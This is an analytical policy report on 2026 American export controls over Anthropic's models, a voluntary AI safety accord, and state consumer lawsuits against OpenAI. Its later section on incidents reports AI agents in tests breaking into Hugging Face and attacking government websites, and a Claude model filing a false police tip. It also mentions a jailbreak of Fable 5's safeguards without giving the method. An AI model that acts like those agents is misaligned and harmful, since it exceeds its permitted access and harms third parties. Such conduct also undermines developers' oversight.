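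A buffer reduces the number of dangerous models missed but causes more false alarms. In the example with 100 models, suppose a lower cut-off raised the share of dangerous models caught from 80% to 95%, and the share of harmless ones flagged from 10% to 25%. The test would miss one dangerous model in every 400 models tested instead of one in every 100. But it would flag an average of 28.5 models in every 100, and only about one in six of those would be dangerous. That might be acceptable if a flag led only to closer monitoring. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public and governments, not AI companies, should decide how much risk to accept, and the size of the buffer is part of that decision.

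## American security controls on AI models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government judged two commercial AI models too dangerous for foreigners to use and imposed controls that lasted 18 days. These controls are part of the fullest record so far of a government treating AI models as a security matter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 5 June | He signs National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 |
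| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires export licences for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Some users get Mythos 5 back; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to approved customers only |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls |
| Early August | Officials finish the voluntary framework but don't publish it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord |
| 15 October | A White House task force holds its first official meeting |
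| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |

### A voluntary label

Order 14409 followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The order gave officials until 1 August to set the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" and to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development met the threshold, give the government up to 30 days of early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. The public might wait longer than 30 days because these partners would get access first.

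According to the text in the Federal Register, the order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only what officials may do under the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law ten days later without breaching the order's wording, though the Center for American Progress reasonably calls the two actions contradictory.

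The order also set up the clearinghouse for software flaws and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It therefore treats covered models as a danger to be controlled but also as a defensive tool to be shared. Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

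The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It adds that government files containing sensitive model details could attract attackers.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 concerns the government's own use of AI. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models faster, buy from several suppliers and work with companies on protecting data centres. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the agencies must also ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. That provision may reflect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic,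 which had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The president had, within one week, treated the most capable models as both a possible threat and a military asset.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable for general use and Mythos only to selected organisations.

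The requirement applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not to lawful permanent residents. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, published in NewsTimes (2026).

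The trigger was a report that researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The report came from another company, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor flaws, which were already known and could be found by other public models.

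The computer security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and sided with Anthropic. He said he found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic and other critics of the controls.

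Anthropic also objected to the standard. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing a model over a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. This seems right, but a workable standard would still have to say how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawal, and the government had not published such a standard.

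On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

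He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that both models were available again the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

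### Is using a model an export?

The legal tool was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately. The department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

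Unlike an exported chip, which leaves the country, Anthropic's models stayed on its servers while users abroad sent questions and received answers. To justify the letter, the Commerce Department would have to show three things, each open to dispute: that a model is a controlled technology, that answering a foreigner's question exports the model, and that the rules the department cited allow a worldwide restriction.

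Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not identify any such item. The firm says this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

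The claim that access is an export is even weaker. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable never sees its weights or code. The department itself published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

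The government's best reply may be that users can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. If the possibility of slow, difficult copying doesn't make sharing that version a controlled release, it is also a poor reason to control access to a model.

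Rozenshtein also suggests that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contains, for example, information needed to build hacking software. This theory avoids the problem of access because the user receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers. A ban on the whole model would still depend on showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

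One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The other lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits better, though it too applies only to exports. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it novel and uncertain. This is an argument for basing a security category on a statute written with AI in mind, since officials using an older law had to describe a worry about hacking as one about exports.

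### The limits on going to court

Companies that think a federal agency has acted unreasonably can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the act's sections on judicial review and from its requirements for public notice and comment. An earlier export law had the same exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, described licensing decisions under that law as "final and unreviewable" (ACUS).

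The exemption closes the ordinary route to court, but judges can generally still consider claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on the grounds that the department had exceeded its authority. It described the harm to its business as "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

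Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what a company can achieve in court when judges have more to review, and how long it takes. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain label in March, and a federal judge partly blocked the label that month. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But the company lost a separate, narrower case on 25 September, when a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

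Judges don't always side with the government or the company on security, but in both cases the government had to defend its reasons. Lin's ruling took more than five months, so an 18-day export control would have ended long before it. A right to sue is therefore not enough for short restrictions, which need a hearing within days, as some bills in Congress would provide.

### OpenAI and the approved customers

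On the day that Anthropic got Mythos 5 partly back, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but after it showed the model to officials before the launch, it agreed to their request for a limited release, though nobody had ordered it to. The company said that GPT-5.6 did not cross its own threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default".

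Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's case as the answer to whether Anthropic had been singled out. The two companies' treatment compares like this:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Licence requirement, with penalties | Request |
| Timing | Days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the model at first | More than 100 approved companies and agencies (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved customers |
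| Time until the government cleared wider use | 18 days | 12 days |

The outcomes were similar, and Sacks's account provides an innocent explanation for the difference in method. He said that officials first asked Anthropic to act and used the law only when it refused, while OpenAI agreed. But this doesn't explain why GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on sale, stayed available. If Anthropic and Stamos are right that other public models could find the same flaws, a rule based on capability would have covered those models too. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

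Neither point proves that the government acted from spite, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same.

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the most capable models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their early-access programmes for cybersecurity themselves. The White House denied that it was requiring the companies to get its approval and said that participation was voluntary.

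Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI was not legally required to wait for approval, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models. S&P Global (2026) reports that when Kessler was asked in Congress what would happen if the next company did not come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

### A licence in all but name?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The description is fair in some respects. A licensing system needs a standard, an official who decides whether an applicant meets it, and a consequence for going ahead without permission. The classified threshold could serve as the standard. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which looks like a decision. The letter to Anthropic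 showed what the consequence might be.

But ordinary licensing, such as that for nuclear reactors, also gives the applicant public requirements, a written decision and a right to appeal. An AI developer under the present system may have none of these. On paper, the developer is also free to release a model without asking permission, but only another refusal would show how far that freedom holds in practice.

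Conner asks which models the unpublished framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for global security because foreign governments can help test safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute did for Anthropic before the release of Fable 5. If the framework discouraged such testing, the United States might protect secrets better but lose a skilled independent evaluator.

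Tech Policy Press proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer basic questions about it, such as what makes a model subject to it. It accepts that the hacking tests should stay classified, but suggests a public threshold of compute or capability so that developers know whether to expect a review. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category in existing export law, in which the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that concern it. Either approach would give companies more information than a private letter to a competitor does.

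Members of both parties raised this problem with Kessler. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policies were increasingly set in private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He is right that a bad rule could hinder defenders, but a company can't follow a standard it doesn't know about, so publishing some standards would probably help security too.

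### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

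Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies promised:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
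4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord covers more dangers than Order 14409 does. It addresses biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and it also covers unintended model behavior, which several signatories had disclosed that summer. But it is a much weaker control. It creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, without the licensing that the FRONTIER Act would use to keep them honest.

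The work is overseen by a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, a defence official and vice chair, is to build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

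An early-warning system of this kind could be valuable for the same reasons that near-miss reports are useful in nuclear power. However, the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the system added no new legal duty. A company would have to guess when a warning would be too late.

The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk. It will deal with hacking, threats to essential infrastructure, biological dangers, dual-use technology, and what the task force calls "model control and accountability". Hiring, lending and bad medical advice are not among the named subjects. No federal statute creates a security category for AI models, but in practice the United States now has something close to one, with an intelligence chief in charge and its own list of risks.

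The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting with the task force, the six signatories accepted the following deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
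| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check. But a company can meet the December auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the audit itself has no deadline. The commitments remain voluntary, and each company writes its own minimum standards.

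### Fast action and uncertain benefits

The June controls were fast. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, whereas the European Commission was still reading replies months after AI agents from two companies had broken out of their tests. The controls were fast partly because Kessler's bureau skipped the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that it would use for a licence application. Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not require that review.

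The government acted in haste, and Rozenshtein warned that its ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried it. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted those employees for Mythos 5. A day of consultation might have caught this, but it would also have left the models available for another day. The shutdown worked only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

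Whether the controls reduced risk is harder to judge. They kept two capable models from both attackers and defenders for 18 days. The think tank CEPA concludes that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. The free-market R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who called it an "own goal". Axios reports that allies abroad also lost some defensive capability. Attackers could also have used other models, and if those were equally good at finding flaws, the controls had almost no benefit.

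Under the invented figures from earlier sections, the 18-day shutdown cost $360 million, or $20 million a day. If the models carried a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $200 billion disaster, switching them off for 18 days prevented only about $10 million of expected harm. On its own, the shutdown would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance were at least about 1 in 27.

The settlement may matter more than the shutdown. Anthropic promised to let officials test new models before release and to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could fill part of the gap in the government's standard. If these commitments halved the yearly risk, they would save $100 million a year and cover the remaining cost in three and a half years. But Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so some of the commitments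 continued existing practice. The government might also have obtained them by negotiation alone, as it did the limited release of GPT-5.6.

### What one country's six months cannot show

Nobody can say whether an attack would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online, because would-be attackers who gave up leave no record and the government has reasons not to describe those it was watching.

The record also comes from a single administration that was already fighting one of the two companies in court. A president on better terms with Anthropic might have settled the matter with a phone call, and a more hostile one might have kept the controls for a year. Six months of evidence is not enough to separate the effects of a security category from the habits of the officials who ran it. It is also impossible to tell from this record how a security statute with published criteria and quick hearings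 would have performed, because Congress had not passed one.

All the restrictions concerned hacking and models that companies kept on their own servers, so they provide little evidence about pathogen risks and almost none about models whose weights anyone can download. Some effects will take years to appear. European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI. If the EU succeeds, the US government will control a smaller share of the world's most capable models, and a letter from the Commerce Department will have less effect.

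## Consumer lawsuits compared with security controls

In June 2026, the federal government restricted Anthropic's models through a private letter and OpenAI's through a request. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in a public 83-page complaint.

### Florida's case

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four are based on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and one of those uses a standard from federal rules on children's privacy. The other six are older kinds of claim: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

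Deception is probably the easiest claim to prove. Florida has to show that OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is difficult if the victim was already in crisis. To collect civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, the state must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

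Most of the evidence was public when Florida sued, including warnings from former employees and advertisements describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers. The complaint also alleges that Altman released GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, without enough safety review. Some of the other evidence is weak. The complaint cites a broadcasters' study that found errors in about 45% of answers about the news, but the study covered several companies' assistants. It also quotes bizarre claims from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations without showing how common such claims were.

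Chat logs may matter more. State prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. That investigation was still under way when the Florida Attorney General announced the civil suit.

The complaint also cites a global security risk, human extinction. In the defective design claim, Florida argues that OpenAI released ChatGPT although its leaders believed AI could cause extinction, and that such dangers outweigh the product's benefits. A jury deciding whether a chatbot is badly designed might therefore have to consider the risk of extinction. The claim doesn't depend on that risk, because the next paragraph of the complaint relies on deaths in Florida.

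Florida's suit against OpenAI has moved slowly, and the parties spent about three months disputing which court should hear it. OpenAI took the case to federal court, and Florida called the company's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). In September, a federal judge found that the court lacked jurisdiction and returned the case to state court, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports.

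On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Florida argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have themselves "asked the government to tie them to the mast". According to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, OpenAI replied that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

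The demand to halt development does not fit the consumer claims well. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a court can order the company to correct its statements and keep children off the product without making it stop training new models. Florida's evidence for a halt is that OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The break-ins are a good reason to doubt the company's control over its models, but this is mainly a security argument. No statute defines an independent guardrail, so a circuit judge in Highlands County would have to decide what counts as one.

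### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the suits rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. General consumer law may therefore cover bad medical advice from chatbots, even though the newer state AI laws do not.

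The model for these suits is New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million in other relief. By comparison, California can collect at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a separate settlement with other states, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

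The eight states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models' goals match human values. No agreed test for this exists, so a court that applied the condition strictly could effectively ban such models.

OpenAI answers that no system can be perfect and that it has built parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It will probably argue, much as Meta has, that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes and that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it. The suits are at an early stage, and another 42 states, led by New York, are investigating the company.

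### Private, federal and commercial cases

People hurt by AI can also sue for themselves. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its main arguments, which are that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. A woman whose husband died in the attack replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

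WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that OpenAI has also said ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources. California's SB 53 excludes that kind of help from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion makes sense for a law about rare capabilities, but the same reasoning is less convincing in an injury case, where a jury may ask why the chatbot kept answering someone who seemed to be planning a murder.

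Some private plaintiffs want to prevent harm as well as win money. In April 2026, a woman suing under the name Jane Doe asked a California court for an urgent order against OpenAI. She alleged that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) explains that she wanted the company to block his account, stop him from opening new ones and tell her if he tried. A court can consider such an order because it concerns one known user and one possible victim, but no comparable order could protect the unknown victims of a future pathogen.

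The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles more routine deception. In 2024, it alleged that DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether the software's work matched a human lawyer's. A settlement completed in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and bars it from repeating such claims without evidence. Consumer enforcement can change with politics too. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation, but it published its reasons both times.

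Commercial disputes can move much faster than Florida's case. Cameo, which sells personalised videos from celebrities, sued OpenAI in October 2025 for naming a feature of its video app "Cameo". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary order against OpenAI on 21 November, less than a month after the suit began (*Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*, 2025). It is far easier to judge whether two companies are using the same name than whether a model is safe to develop.

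### How the procedures compare

The security column below describes the June export controls on Anthropic, the clearest American example so far.

| | Consumer enforcement | Commercial litigation | Security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the case | Attorney general or FTC | The business that was harmed | A federal official |
| When the state can act | After a violation, or when one is likely | Only through a court, once a business sues | Before any harm, on a prediction |
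| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | The official's judgement |
| Access to evidence | Demands for documents before suing, then court-ordered disclosure | Court-ordered disclosure by both sides | Government tests, intelligence and what companies share |
| Secrecy | Mostly public, with some sealed documents | Same, with protection for trade secrets | Private letter and possibly classified reasons |
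| Defendant's chance to answer | Before judgment, and usually before an injunction | Same, except in emergencies | After the order takes effect |
| Victims' role | Witnesses, who may receive money | The victim is the plaintiff | None |
| Remedy | Penalties, refunds, changes to the product | Damages or an injunction | Loss of access until officials lift the order |
| Appeal | Higher court | Higher court | Very limited |
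| Typical time | Months or years | Weeks for an urgent order, years for a judgment | Hours to impose, 18 days in force |

Florida's consumer protection statute lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a company that is likely to break the law, even if no one has been injured yet. Consumer lawsuits and security controls therefore differ less in timing than the usual contrast between compensation and prevention suggests. The larger difference is that Uthmeier needs a judge to agree before OpenAI has to change anything, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick needed only to send a letter.

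Congress could change several entries in the last column, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would add a quick hearing and an appeal. The secrecy would be harder to remove, although courts already have ways to manage confidential evidence. In trade secret cases, for example, a judge can let lawyers and experts read documents that they may not show to anyone else. OpenAI and Apple are suing each other over trade secrets, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*.

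Outsiders can also take part in a public court case. Former national security officials, a federal employees' union, trade associations and Catholic theologians filed briefs in Anthropic's litigation against the government, according to Law360. None of them could have commented on the June letter before it took effect.

### Incidents that fit neither side

Some of the most worrying events of 2026 were hard to categorize. They happened during tests or other work by AI agents, and the victims were not customers who had bought a faulty product.

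| Incident | Who was harmed | Who investigated | Rules that might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company | Hugging Face | OpenAI; state attorneys general and the European Commission demanded information | Computer-crime, consumer and privacy laws; EU AI Act |
| OpenAI's agents tried to hack US government websites and got into an Australian health department site | The agencies that run the sites | OpenAI | Computer-crime law |
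| A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | The police, and potentially anyone the tip implicated | Anthropic | Laws on false reports |

The main federal computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. To use it over the break-ins, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant to cause the intrusion, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend their agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face could instead sue OpenAI for negligence. It wouldn't need a contract with OpenAI, but it would have to show what the breach cost.

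State attorneys general treated the breach partly as a consumer matter. In August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. They also suggested that the company may have violated consumer and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their letter had no legal force by itself, but Florida had already sued OpenAI when it signed, and five other signatories sued in October. OpenAI therefore had reason to take the letter seriously, much as it had when federal officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

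The weak point in the consumer theory is that Hugging Face was not misled into buying anything, so the states would probably need to show that OpenAI had deceived the public about its safety or exposed personal data. Security rules also fit the case poorly. Export controls restrict who may use a model, so they would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running the same test, and the "covered" label would not have required OpenAI to contain its agents.

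The false tip is a smaller incident but even harder to classify. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it through a real police website for information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report what had happened, which the police called "unacceptable". In October, the company said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

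Pennsylvania punishes people who knowingly give the police false information, but no one at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip when the model sent it. The police hadn't bought the model, so consumer law offers little help, and one false tip doesn't threaten national security. The model was a Haiku, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, so a category reserved for models with the strongest hacking abilities probably wouldn't cover it. If the tip had sounded credible and named an innocent person, that person could have suffered serious harm without any special AI rule applying.

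A duty to tell affected people promptly would have been more useful here than deciding the category. The police could have discarded the tip in July if Anthropic had been monitoring its tests closely and had called them. That duty could also cover Hugging Face, without anyone having to decide whether the victim is a consumer, a business or part of the state.

### If security agencies handled everything

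Moving such cases entirely to security agencies would take away victims' best chance of compensation. An agency can suspend a model, but the June letter provided no money to anyone, even the businesses that lost a tool they relied on. The shooting victims' families could get nothing from a similar order, even if it made another attack less likely. A statute could add a compensation fund, but someone would still have to decide who deserved payment, which courts already do.

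The public would also lose evidence. Florida's consumer lawsuit quotes the private diary of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Documents held by a security agency rarely become available to other investigators in this way.

A third loss would be precedent. If the federal court decides whether ChatGPT is a product, it will publish its reasons, and lawyers in other cases can use or attack them. The decision would affect Florida's claims about defective design, and possibly a hospital's claim after an AI-assisted attack on its power supply. A letter to one company doesn't settle how officials will treat others, so OpenAI had to guess how they would treat GPT-5.6.

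However, courts often produce less evidence and precedent than this suggests, because most civil cases settle. Meta's settlement avoids a final ruling on many of the states' claims, and the order against DoNotPay came without a trial. Companies also often insist on confidentiality when they settle with individuals. Litigation has the greatest advantage when at least some plaintiffs refuse to settle.

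### If consumer law handled everything

Relying only on consumer law would leave a gap in prevention, mainly because honesty is a good defence against a claim of deception. A developer could sell a model to research laboratories and warn every buyer that it can help design a pathogen. The developer would have deceived nobody, but the danger would remain. Florida's law also forbids unfair practices that cause substantial injury, if consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. This ban covers more conduct, but it tests for injury to consumers, and the people a pathogen kills may live in another country and never have heard of the product.

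Private groups that want to sue before a disaster face the same problem. CBS News reports that nonprofit organisations have sued Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, accusing them of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks. In an American federal court, such plaintiffs must usually show an actual or imminent injury of their own, which is hard to do when everyone on Earth shares the risk.

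Another gap is that states may be unable to obtain or use classified evidence. If the National Security Agency knew that a hostile group was using a chatbot to study a power grid, Florida's lawyers might never learn of it. Even if they did, the federal government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court, and a case that depended on it could fail. This gap matters much less for ordinary deception, because a state can prove false advertising without secret intelligence.

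Consumer lawsuits are much slower than security controls, but how much slower depends on the request. Almost four months after it sued, Florida was still only asking for a temporary injunction, and New Mexico's case against Meta took more than two and a half years to go from the complaint to the judge's order in August. Cameo got its order in weeks. An attorney general who asked a court only to suspend one dangerous feature, with strong evidence of immediate harm, might also get a quick answer. Florida combined that kind of request with a halt to model development, which gives OpenAI much more to contest. Even so, a court order would rarely take effect as quickly as the Commerce Department's, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

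### Running both at once

Consumer and security cases already run in parallel. Nine states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT while federal officials oversee the company's promises under the September accord and the European Commission examines how it contains its agents. Florida's prosecutors are also conducting their criminal investigation alongside the civil suit. None of these cases has to wait for the others, because officials deciding whether a model is dangerous now need different facts from a jury deciding what the company promised and whom it hurt.

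If an AI-assisted attack shut down a city's power grid, a federal agency could suspend the model that day, and the family of a patient whose ventilator stopped could sue later. But the agency might classify the test results the family needed for its case. It could reduce this problem by giving the court an unclassified summary.

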